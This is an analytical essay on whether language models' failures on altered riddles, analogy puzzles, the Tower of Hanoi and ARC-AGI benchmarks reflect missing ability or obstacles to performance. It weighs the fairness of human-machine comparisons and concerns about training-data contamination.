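In the Princeton riddle study, Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of the famous riddles but only about a third of the altered versions. The model may be unable to read a riddle as written, or it may have that ability but have been misled by its memory of the famous version. The scores fit both explanations. Psychologists face the same uncertainty whenever a person does badly on a test.

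### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they actually say, including slips and distractions. In 2020 the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines the two terms without assuming that a machine can know anything. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

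A test score doesn't prove that someone has or lacks an ability. A student can do well by cheating, or know the material and do badly because they panic.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers question what both successes and failures show about people's abilities, but question only the successes of language models. Researchers ask whether a model succeeded by cheating, for example by memorizing the answers, but rarely whether something like panic made it fail. Millière and Rathkopf think the motive is respectable, since researchers want to avoid crediting machines with human abilities on thin evidence. But they argue that treating models differently from people without a good reason is also a bias.

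A skeptic can argue for reading human and model failures differently because people who fail a laboratory puzzle have usually shown the ability elsewhere. For example, some chess players missed a shorter win when a familiar one was available, but players of the same strength found it once the familiar win was gone. Millière and Rathkopf themselves say that psychologists interpret human scores using many assumptions about how people normally work, and that these may not hold for language models. Without such assumptions, though, a researcher is no more justified in reading a model's failure as inability than in reading its success as ability. The skeptic's argument holds only where someone has looked for the model's ability under better conditions and not found it.

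### What can hide an ability in a model

Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of interfering factor in language models, each with a rough human counterpart.

**Auxiliary demands** are things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. In a 2024 study, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank used two methods to test whether models are sensitive to grammar. They asked models which of two numbered sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they also checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. Models often did better on the probability check. Answering the question also requires giving an explicit verdict, and a system can lack that skill while still following the grammar.

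A failure can come from **too little computation**, as when a student can't do a sum in her head but solves it at once on paper. Models that must answer immediately are in a similar position. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that refines its internal state over an adjustable number of rounds before producing a word. One test sentence described someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to fill in what that was. After a few rounds it rated "jars" the likelier word, but with more rounds and no other change it rated "glow sticks", the correct answer, likelier.

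**Interference** occurs when a system has a suitable method but another process overrides it, as when a bilingual child's second language makes it harder to recall words on a vocabulary test in the first. In 2022, Neel Nanda and colleagues found a clear case in a small network they trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network had already formed a general method, but it kept doing badly on new sums until further training removed the answers it had memorized.

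Interference is hard to use as evidence in this debate because it could explain almost any failure on an altered problem. Suppose a model says that the cowboy's horse is called Friday when the cowboy left on Monday. A defender can say that a remembered answer overrode the model's ability to count days. A skeptic would agree that the model relied on memory, and would dispute only whether it had a working method to override. This can be checked, because a model that has the method should do better when the problem no longer resembles the famous one. Malek and colleagues' disguised puzzles are a partial test. The disguise raised GPT-4o's score, so interference probably explains some of its errors, but the model still failed almost half the puzzles.

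### Nested sentences

Three disputes show how hard it can be to tell a missing ability from a limit on using it. The oldest concerns grammar. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models can match verbs to subjects when one clause sits inside another. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", "are" must agree with "keys" and "holds" with "man". The researchers gave four versions of GPT-2 the beginnings of such sentences and compared the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms, so guessing would be right half the time.

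On shorter sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are red", the models made almost no mistakes on the inner verb. Adding three words between "man" and "holds" made them do worse than chance in one arrangement, with "man" singular and the nouns on either side plural. Given "The keys that the man near the cabinets", they tended to prefer "hold" to "holds". They still did better than chance on the outer verb, although it is further from its subject.

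The contrast with humans in the title comes from *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers that used Italian sentences. People also found the inner verb harder, but they stayed above chance, and lengthening the inner clause did not significantly increase their errors.

Andrew Lampinen, who also led the study of content effects, disputed the comparison in 2023. According to Millière and Rathkopf, he argued that the human participants had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models saw the sentences with no explanation of the task. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt to make up for this, the models he tested did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any that people had faced. *Language Models as Models of Language*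 (2024) reports that he also found people were close to chance the first few times they met the difficult sentences, even after their training. GPT-2 had therefore failed to match people who had practised.

A handful of example sentences can hardly teach a model English grammar, since its parameters stay fixed while it reads them, but they might suggest a shortcut that works for one sentence pattern. The models' success on more deeply nested sentences makes a shortcut less likely. GPT-2, released in 2019, may still have lacked the ability, and its failure now matters mainly as a warning against comparing trained people with unprepared models.

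### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string turn into another and must make the same change to a new string. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say that i j k l becomes i j k m. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 undergraduates on most problems of this type. They concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in GPT-3.

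Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3's training data might have included similar puzzles from the web. They rewrote the test puzzles with a shuffled alphabet and showed that alphabet to the solver.

Suppose that b f z t becomes b f z n, and the question is what p d i c becomes.

1. Only the last letter has changed, from t to n.
2. In this alphabet n comes straight after t, so the rule is to replace the last letter with the one that follows it.
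3. The letter after c is s, so the answer is p d i s.

Someone who took the change literally as "put n at the end" would answer p d i n. That rule also fits the example, but the researchers on both sides count that answer as wrong.

Hodel and West also made a harder version in which the new letter is two places further on. The 121 University of Washington students who were given these problems scored about as well on them as on the ordinary puzzles. GPT-3 got fewer than one in ten right on four of the six kinds of change. It did much better at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, where the answer uses only letters already in the string.

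Hodel and West used the students only to check that the new puzzles were reasonable. They don't think comparing a system with people can settle whether it can reason about new problems. They point out that adults would outscore children on these puzzles, yet nobody would conclude that children lack that ability.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) reports a larger test on 263 people recruited online and three GPT models. The problems used the ordinary alphabet, 28 shuffled alphabets, and some alphabets made of symbols instead of letters. Some problems had one to three twists, such as a reversed string or doubled letters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers across all these alphabets, but the figures for two and three twists, and GPT-3's figure for one twist, leave out symbols.

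| Solver | No twist | One twist | Two twists | Three twists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 |

On the simplest problems, people's scores hardly depended on the alphabet, while the models' scores fell sharply when the alphabet changed, especially with symbols. With one twist, people also did much worse when symbols replaced letters. With three twists, all scores were low whatever the alphabet.

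### Whether counting was the obstacle

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, answered their critics by arguing that shuffled alphabets impose an auxiliary demand. A solver has to turn letters into positions by counting along a list, and they argued that language models are bad at counting. They let a version of GPT-4 write and run code. Without being told how to use it, the model typically had the code look up the positions. In the example above, b f z t is at positions 6, 7, 8, 9 and changes to 6, 7, 8, 10, so p d i c, at positions 21, 22, 23, 24, changes to 21, 22, 23, 25. GPT-4 did about as well as 196 people recruited online when it could use code, and significantly worse than them when it couldn't.

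Webb and colleagues admit that people don't write code to solve such puzzles. Millière and Rathkopf wouldn't count that against the model. They call dismissing a method because people don't use it "mechanistic chauvinism", and they ask instead whether the method is general. A table of memorized sums fails that test because it can't handle a new sum, while an unfamiliar but general way of adding would pass. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) similarly warn against assuming that a mechanism sufficient for a visual task is also necessary for it.

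Lewis and Mitchell reject this explanation, arguing that nobody needs to know that c is the 24th letter of a shuffled alphabet to see that s comes after it. They had also separately tested whether the models could name the letter before or after a given one in such an alphabet. GPT-4 was right at least 97% of the time, yet it solved only 45% of the simplest analogies. Lewis and Mitchell add that code helped less with repairing or sorting a sequence, where positions are less useful.

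The two versions of GPT-4 also differed in how they answered. Webb and colleagues told the version without code access to give only the answer, while the version with it usually reasoned at length first. The longer reasoning may have produced some of the improvement. The result is still good evidence that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles under better conditions, but weaker evidence that difficulty with counting had stopped it.

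Each puzzle in Lewis and Mitchell's second set was a three-by-three grid of digits with a pattern and an empty square. When the empty square was in its usual place at the bottom right, GPT-4 beat people by 81% to 72%. When it could be anywhere, people scored 77% and GPT-4 only 48%. GPT-4 could say where the empty square was in all nine positions, so it had understood the layout. Perhaps the usual layout suits a language model because the missing digit is what comes next in the text. Difficulty with counting along an alphabet can't explain GPT-4's drop, because these puzzles didn't involve an alphabet.

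Unequal preparation doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Lewis and Mitchell gave the models instructions close to the human ones, with a worked example, but all three did better with a shorter prompt that had no example. The models date from 2023 or earlier and answered without reasoning first, so their scores are poor evidence about today's reasoning models, which might solve most of these puzzles.

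### The tower with eight discs

The Tower of Hanoi results that Marcus used come from *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025). They gave each model the rules, a worked example with three discs and up to 64,000 tokens, and asked for a complete list of moves. A program checked every move and accepted any legal list that ended with the tower on the right peg, even if it was longer than necessary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, which take at least 31 moves, but almost always failed with eight, which take at least 255.

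The most common objection is that the models reached their output limit, or stopped because they were close to it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes this explanation, in which the list of moves doubles in length with each added disc and a model nearing its limit stops early. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that in preliminary tests, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, were highly accurate on 15 discs when asked for a short program that prints the moves. The paper also argues that the number of moves is a bad measure of difficulty, since each move requires only a trivial decision.

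Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models go wrong long before they run out of tokens. On towers of eight discs, the first illegal move typically came around move 40. In a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, Claude went wrong after about four. The revised paper leaves out towers of more than 12 discs, for which length might matter. The team also found that the models wrote less reasoning once the puzzles became too hard, although they had plenty of tokens left. This fits the suggestion that the models gave up, but not the suggestion that they ran out of tokens.

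A subtler version of the objection is that small slips add up. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) points out that a solver with any steady tendency to make mistakes will almost surely fail a long enough task. If each move is right with probability *p*, the chance of *n* correct moves in a row is *p*ⁿ. For a solver who gets 99% of moves right, this gives:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect list |
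|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |

A steep fall in the score therefore doesn't require a change in how well the solver understands the puzzle. But a constant error rate doesn't fit the Apple results very well. If the first mistake comes around move 40, the solver gets about one move in 40 wrong, and at that rate it would finish the five-disc tower only about 46% of the time. Claude nearly always finished it. Claude also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs, yet passed move 100 with ten. The mistakes seem to depend on the size of the tower, which they shouldn't if the model is following one simple procedure and occasionally slipping.

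Random choice between likely tokens doesn't explain the collapse either. When Shojaee and colleagues turned this randomness off, DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight discs. With it on, the model solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles and collapsed at nine.

Mirzadeh told Marcus that giving the models the solution method did not help them with the Tower of Hanoi. It also did not help with a puzzle about jumping checkers, whose solution is probably less familiar to them. So the models could apparently state the method, or write it as a program, without being able to carry it out move by move. Whether they were competent depends on whether competence means knowing the method or being able to carry it out. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports that a system built from several components around language models completed more than a million steps without a mistake, about as many as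 a tower of 20 discs needs. Language models can evidently make the individual moves, and the difficulty is in making a long series of them without error.

Shojaee and colleagues collected no human scores. The claim that many people would fail with eight discs came from the anonymous account that Marcus cited, and the retold versions of the puzzle that psychologists studied take only five moves. The tower can be solved by moving the smallest disc every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only other legal move in between. A patient adult who knows this rule would probably finish with real discs but fail when dictating all 255 moves from memory. Until someone tests this, the tower is weak support for the reply that people fail too.

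### When an excuse can be tested

An appeal to hidden ability could excuse any failure, since conditions are never ideal. Millière and Rathkopf want to treat each case as an empirical question, and human experiments show one way to do this. Gick and Holyoak suspected that students who failed the tumour problem had not thought to use the general's story. In one experiment, nearly all of them solved the problem after a hint that did not say which story to use or how to use it. The explanation was justified because Gick and Holyoak identified an obstacle and showed that removing it let students solve the problem without being given the answer.

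Explanations that excuse human errors can also fail when tested. In the Wason selection task, fewer than half of the participants chose the right pair of cards even after strong prompting about the card they had missed. Overlooking a card therefore can't have been the main reason for their mistakes, and many people may not have the ability that the abstract version of the task requires.

By this test, some explanations for models' failures hold up better than others. Lampinen's holds up well, because a few examples were enough to remove the models' disadvantage. Difficulty with counting is a weaker explanation, because GPT-4 could find the next letter when asked and still failed the analogies. Output length is a poor one, because the mistakes came too early for a length limit to have caused them. Letting a model write a program removes that limit, but it also changes the task. Shojaee and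 colleagues note that the solution is well known and probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce the program from memory.

A better test of the Tower of Hanoi would keep the task and vary one thing at a time. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) partly does this with a prompt that describes a tower of ten discs, explains how to work out any move, and asks for only the first 30 moves. The discs' labels are jumbled, with the three smallest labelled 0, 7 and 8, so a memorized list of moves is useless. For move 12, the solver writes 12 in binary as 1100. The rightmost 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disc, labelled 8, moves. Neither the length of the answer nor ignorance of the method could explain a failure on this prompt.

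Researchers can also look for the ability inside the model, which Millière and Rathkopf consider the most direct approach. They warn that finding something in a network that resembles a method doesn't prove that the network uses it. Qu and Gomes avoided this problem on the kiwi-style questions by intervening on the network itself. Strengthening the parts of Llama-3.3-70B that work against the mistaken plan corrected about half of its wrong answers, far more than strengthening other, randomly chosen parts did. That is good evidence of interference in many of those cases. In the other half, the model may have had no correct plan to recover.

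The definition of competence leaves open which conditions count as ideal, and if they are stretched far enough, any system can be called competent. A reasonable limit is to allow changes to the conditions but not to the solver. This permits worked examples, more time and scratch paper, but not retraining a model on the puzzle until it succeeds, since that may create the ability instead of revealing it. The limit is less clear for people because they learn as they go. Lampinen's observation about people's first few attempts suggests that some of the human advantage in the nested sentences came from learning during the experiment.

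### What a fair comparison needs

People and models rarely worked under the same conditions in these disputes.

| Study | What people had | What models had |
|---|---|---|
| Nested sentences, Lakretz and colleagues | Instructions, training and feedback, in an earlier experiment | The beginning of each sentence |
| Letter strings, Hodel and West | An extra example to introduce the new alphabet; course credit | The alphabet and the problem |
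| Letter strings, Lewis and Mitchell | A worked example; $7 for 20 to 30 minutes | The alphabet and the problem |
| Letter strings, Webb and colleagues | A worked example; $3 for up to ten minutes | An order to give only the answer, or freedom to reason and run code |
| Tower of Hanoi, Shojaee and colleagues | No human participants | The rules, a worked example and up to 64,000 tokens, but no code |

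Instructions and examples should give people and models the same information, because a solver that doesn't know what the task is can't show any ability at it. Using the same wording is less important. The human instructions suited the GPT models less well than a shorter prompt did, so a careful study would try several versions with both people and models, pick the best for each, and then run the real test on new problems.

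Researchers who want to know how well people and models reason unaided should not let the models run code or the people use paper. If the aim is to learn what each can achieve, both should have whatever normally helps them. Researchers can't answer either question if they give tools to only one side. A list on a screen is also a kind of tool. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people can look back at a shuffled alphabet, which makes it easier for them than for a model to keep track of positions.

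Equal time is harder to arrange because people and computers work at different speeds. The nearest equivalent is an equal chance to work things out before answering, so an experiment that gives people ten minutes to think should let a model write out its reasoning. Reporting how scores change with extra time or tokens is more informative than choosing one limit.

Incentives matter because people may fail a problem by not trying. Lewis and Mitchell withheld payment from participants who failed simple attention checks, and in one experiment they paid an extra dollar for each correct answer. Money doesn't always help, since Lampinen and colleagues' 50 pence bonus made no significant difference on the selection task. A bonus wouldn't motivate a model, but models may have learned in training to keep their answers short. The closest counterpart to a bonus would be an explicit instruction to write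 out every move, even if the list is long.

Studies also need to describe the people they test. Lewis and Mitchell's participants, who all had perfect approval records on the recruitment site, did better on the simplest original letter-string problems than the undergraduates in Webb's first study. Whether a model beats "humans" can therefore depend on which group the researchers chose. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) repeat their complaint that some studies omit the number of human participants or how expert they were in *Author Correction*, a correction to their paper on how to run such comparisons. In the paper itself, *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, they praise studies that use the same trials for people and machines, pilot the materials, recruit many participants and guard against memorization.

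An average score can also hide the effect of an irrelevant detail. In another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments, solvers chose which of two stories was a better analogy to a third. GPT-4 got 86% right and people 78%. But GPT-4 was right in all 18 cases when the correct story came first and in only 13 of 18 when it came second, while the order made no difference to people. Eighteen stories is a small sample, but changing an irrelevant detail such as the order is an easy way to check whether a high score depends on it.

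Testing people and AI systems under identical conditions can still be unfair, since the same page of instructions may burden one more than the other. But a researcher who adjusts the conditions until the burdens seem equal can keep adjusting until the preferred side wins. Reporting each solver's score both with and without the same kinds of help would let readers see how much each one depends on that help.

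## What counts as a new problem for a person and for a machine

Whether a problem is new depends on the solver as well as the problem, because a person and a model bring different experience to it even when they get the same instructions, time and tools. A language model has read far more than anyone could in a lifetime, so it may have memorized a riddle that puzzles most adults. A person has spent years moving among things and watching them fall, spill and bounce. A puzzle about a ball hitting a wall may therefore be familiar to a five-year-old but new to a system that has only read about balls.

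### Skill that practice can buy

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposes a definition of intelligence that takes the solver's past into account. Chollet argues that a person who plays chess well must be good at learning, and probably at learning other things too, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its programmers may have written the skill in, or the program may have practised on far more games than any person could play.

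Chollet writes that developers can "buy" skill for a machine with built-in knowledge or data. His example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat top human players, but within days of its opening to the public, non-champion players found reliable ways to beat it.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. For each task, the learner's credit is roughly

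skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience),

averaged over a range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks we care about. Of two learners who reach the same skill on the same task, the one that needed twice as much information gets half the credit. Experience here means only information that is relevant and still new to the learner. If a quick learner has all it needs after ten examples, the next ninety don't count against it, but a slow learner that needed all hundred is charged for all of them.

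### When the old method stops working

Generalization difficulty measures how far a solver must depart from what worked in practice. Chollet defines it with the length of computer programs. Let *T* be the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice examples, and *S* the shortest one that does well enough on the test. Then

generalization difficulty = *H*(*S* | *T*) ÷ *H*(*S*),

where *H*(*S*) is the length of *S*, and *H*(*S* | *T*) is the length of the program still needed to produce *S* by someone who already has *T*. If the practised method also passes the test, the difficulty is zero. If the practised method is no help at all, it is one.

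In his illustration, a learner sees −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if the number is above zero". The rule fails on the next number, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A learner that had kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, but its program would have been longer.

The kiwi problem is similar. If every practice problem used all the numbers in its text, the shortest successful method would be to use them all, and that method fails when the problem mentions five small kiwis. The method still works on questions where only the names and numbers have changed, so their generalization difficulty is close to zero. By this measure, a large drop on renamed questions would be a worse sign than a large drop on the kiwi problem, but the large drops occurred on the kiwi problem.

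A problem can also be new to a system without being new to the people who built it. In the 1960s the program ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests, but its programmer had in effect solved them in advance. Chollet wants the test to be new to both the system and its developers. In this version of his measure, anything the developers built in lowers the credit twice, because it makes the problem easier and also counts as prior knowledge.

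### Weighing a person's failure against a model's

On Chollet's account, equal failure rates don't imply equal intelligence. Suppose a person and a model both miss half of a set of altered riddles. The model has probably read thousands of riddles and the person a few dozen, so the model has made poorer use of its experience. This supports skeptics of AI generalization, because pointing out that people fail too ignores the difference in preparation.

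The same reasoning can count against people. Some adults say that soup on the table gets warmer when somebody turns on the stove, even though they have spent decades around stoves. A model that makes this mistake has mostly read about stoves.

We also learn little from a failure when the task lies outside what the solver is equipped for. Chollet mentions that people are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, a task close to the navigation that human brains evolved for. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules, always going to the farthest remaining point. He concludes that human intelligence is specialized, not that people lack it, and he applies the same principle to machines. A system without people's inborn assumptions about objects and space would be at a "critical disadvantage" on tasks that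 rely on them.

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a person or a large model. No general procedure finds the shortest program for a task, and Chollet concedes that measuring everything a solver already knows would be impractical. A defender of the models could also argue that their training on text corresponds to human evolution rather than to human experience, and so shouldn't count as practice. Chollet partly answers this by pointing out that evolution can pass on only a little information, about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time, and that people share much of this inborn knowledge with other animals. That is hardly comparable to the text a model trains on. But a person's years of seeing and handling things would still count as practice, and Buckner's attempt to quantify an infant's ten minutes with a toy shows how uncertain the total would be.

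### A line that bounces

Chollet couldn't measure experience, so he tried to make it irrelevant by inventing problems that nobody had practised and that require only what nearly everyone knows from early childhood. He called the collection the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and its successors are called ARC-AGI. The original had 1,000 tasks, mostly made by hand. Each gives about three pairs of grids of coloured squares, and in each pair a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

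In one task, the rule extends a diagonal line until it hits a red obstacle, where it rebounds.

1. The solver compares the two grids in each example and sees that the obstacle has stayed where it was while the line has grown.
2. She notices that the line changes direction where it meets the obstacle, and that this happens in every example.
3. She draws the whole output for the new grid, square by square, including its height and width. Every square must be right, and she has three tries.

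The task is designed for a solver who sees the red squares as one object, expects objects to affect each other by touching, and recognizes a diagonal. These assumptions about the solver come from core knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with basic expectations about objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and geometry. ARC tasks avoid words, arrows, and anything else that people learn from their culture. Chollet admits that psychologists haven't settled what people know innately and that ARC may not capture it well.

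### What "solvable by people" means

In 2019, Chollet's human baseline for the original ARC came from only three people, all with high IQs. At least one of them solved each task. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grid with more complicated rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that more than 400 untrained people helped calibrate ARC-AGI-2. They took about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for the original ARC.

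Each task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two people, but the average score usually quoted for people is 60%. A LessWrong post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, puts the average at 53% or lower for the 120 tasks used to test commercial models, because on average about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried a task solved it. The post adds that GPT-5.2 and a system built on Gemini 3 Pro had passed this average. A model that scores 70% therefore beats the average participant but still misses tasks that some participants solved. Whether it has reached "human level" depends on whether that means beating the average participant or solving every task that at least some participants solved.

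ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static grids with 135 small games. The player sees a picture of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. To keep the games distinct, the foundation checked whether one program could solve two of them with at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too similar. This check applies Chollet's idea of measuring novelty by program length.

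People played ARC-AGI-3 games in a test centre in San Francisco for a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten members of the public tried each game, with one attempt each, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize bases its statement that people can solve 100% of the games on this rule, not on how often people finish them. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives figures for the 25 public games that add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, while only two of 14 finished another. The public games are also easier than the private ones on which ARC Prize scores the models.

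A player who fails to finish may still have learned most of the game. In the game that only two people completed, four others got through all but the last level. Players had about 20 minutes for each game, but the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, perhaps because stuck players could earn more by moving on.

The selection of games for the test also favours people. The foundation tried 414 candidate games on people and kept 135. It rejected or revised games that too few people could finish, but had no equivalent rule for models. The final set therefore leaves out many puzzles that people find impossible.

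### From half a percent to 99.9

ARC-AGI-3 scores each level by dividing the number of moves in a human baseline by the number the solver used, then squaring the result. A solver who needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one who needs ten times as many gets 1%. At release, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The ARC Prize Foundation later changed it to the median of the players who completed the level, which raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

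The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. That score is less informative than it looks because later levels carry more weight. A system that finished only the introductory level of every five-level game, using 3.7 times as many moves as the baseline, would also score about 0.5%. Still, the models were clearly far behind people, who regularly finished whole games.

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same private games with the standard harness. It scored 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows a model each picture, collects its move and controls what it can remember. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from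 one move to the next and condenses long histories to fit the model's input limit.

The table gives Astra's scores in percent for different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Astra therefore probably lost most of the missing points because it didn't remember the game, not because it thought too little about each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in July for GPT-5.6 Sol. Once Sol could keep its reasoning and condense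 its history, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

Both harnesses are reasonable, for different purposes. The standard one shows how models from different companies compare, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. TNW notes that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the players in San Francisco remembered what they had tried a minute earlier and did not have to rely on notes. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the criticism that OpenAI's rivals cannot use this adapter. That criticism matters for ranking companies, but much less for judging whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game.

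With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing many more moves than people even after they could solve the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong about the leading models. The score doesn't count thinking between moves or cost. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the people cost about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

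### Objections to the tests

*momom2's Shortform*, on the forum GreaterWrong, calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that would produce it. It objects that the baseline includes only people who succeeded, and that nothing shows the average person would score 100%. This is a fair criticism of how ARC Prize presented the March results. The average player would have scored well below 100%, since in more than half of all attempts on the public games the player did not complete the last level, which carries the most weight. But a baseline made from successful players makes a machine's success more impressive, so the objection is not a reason to dismiss Astra's result.

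Another objection is that the tasks suit human eyes. A person sees shapes at a glance, while a model typically receives each picture as 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines how well systems do on ARC-AGI-3. It also reports a score of 16.53 on the foundation's hidden competition games, which entrants must play offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours.

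The foundation disagrees that perception is what holds the leading models back. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University that let it search and rearrange its history with Python code, so the pictures contained the information it needed. But code can also make up for poor perception by finding shapes the model would otherwise miss, and people had no such help. On another game, Opus scored 0.0% with or without the harness, but only two of 14 people finished that game, so not every failure on it needs a special explanation.

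Chollet replies to this kind of objection that any test of intelligence has to favour some range of tasks, and that the tasks people care about are the only range we know how to assess. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure human-like intelligence. But a model could then fail an ARC task because it lacks a person's built-in assumptions about space, and not because it is bad at learning.

The most serious difficulty is preparation. The grids of ARC-AGI-1 and 2 were meant to be new to everyone, but developers could have a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on its own successful reasoning, millions of times over. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC, yet the model's reasoning included "Green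 (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. Another grid is hardly a novel problem for a system with that much practice, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

For ARC-AGI-3 the foundation therefore published only 25 games and deliberately made the private ones different. This rules out memorizing the private games, but developers could still train a model on thousands of imitations. ARC Prize did not say in its account of Astra's results whether OpenAI had prepared the model this way. Earlier models' failures are easier to interpret, since any preparation should have raised their scores.

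The people were also partly prepared. The designers tried to avoid similarities with existing games, but ARC Prize describes one of the new games as "maze-like", with guards and moving patrols, which would feel familiar to anyone who has played many video games. ARC Prize chose participants without regard to puzzle-solving experience and did not separate the scores of regular players from those of others. Separate scores would show how much of the human baseline comes from practice.

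### Discovery as the standard

Skeptics who want a general intelligence to produce new knowledge don't accept a score of 99.9% on unfamiliar games as enough. The foundation's March paper says machines able to adapt efficiently enough to make "paradigm-shifting innovation" were "still well outside our reach". It gives current models' weakness in novel domains as a key reason they fall short of AGI.

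Most people never make a scientific discovery, let alone one that changes a field. Chen and colleagues put revolutionary discoveries in a tier of evidence that they don't require of individuals. If general intelligence required making a discovery, almost everyone would lack it.

The skeptic can answer that humanity as a whole does make discoveries. People worked out farming, algebra and quantum mechanics without an older civilization's library to learn from, while language models start with the written results. The few who made these discoveries had the same kind of mind as everyone else, so on this view machines should be compared with the whole species, not with an ordinary person who has discovered nothing.

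This answer shifts the comparison from individuals to humanity as a whole. Chollet notes in a footnote that people who pool their efforts over time, or use outside tools, can solve problems that individuals cannot, though he thinks this makes them only somewhat more general. The machine counterpart of humanity would be a very large number of model copies working for years with tools and shared records, not one model answering one question. If one person's discovery is evidence about everyone's abilities because people share a kind of mind, then one model's discovery should also be evidence about all its copies, perhaps stronger evidence, since the copies are identical.

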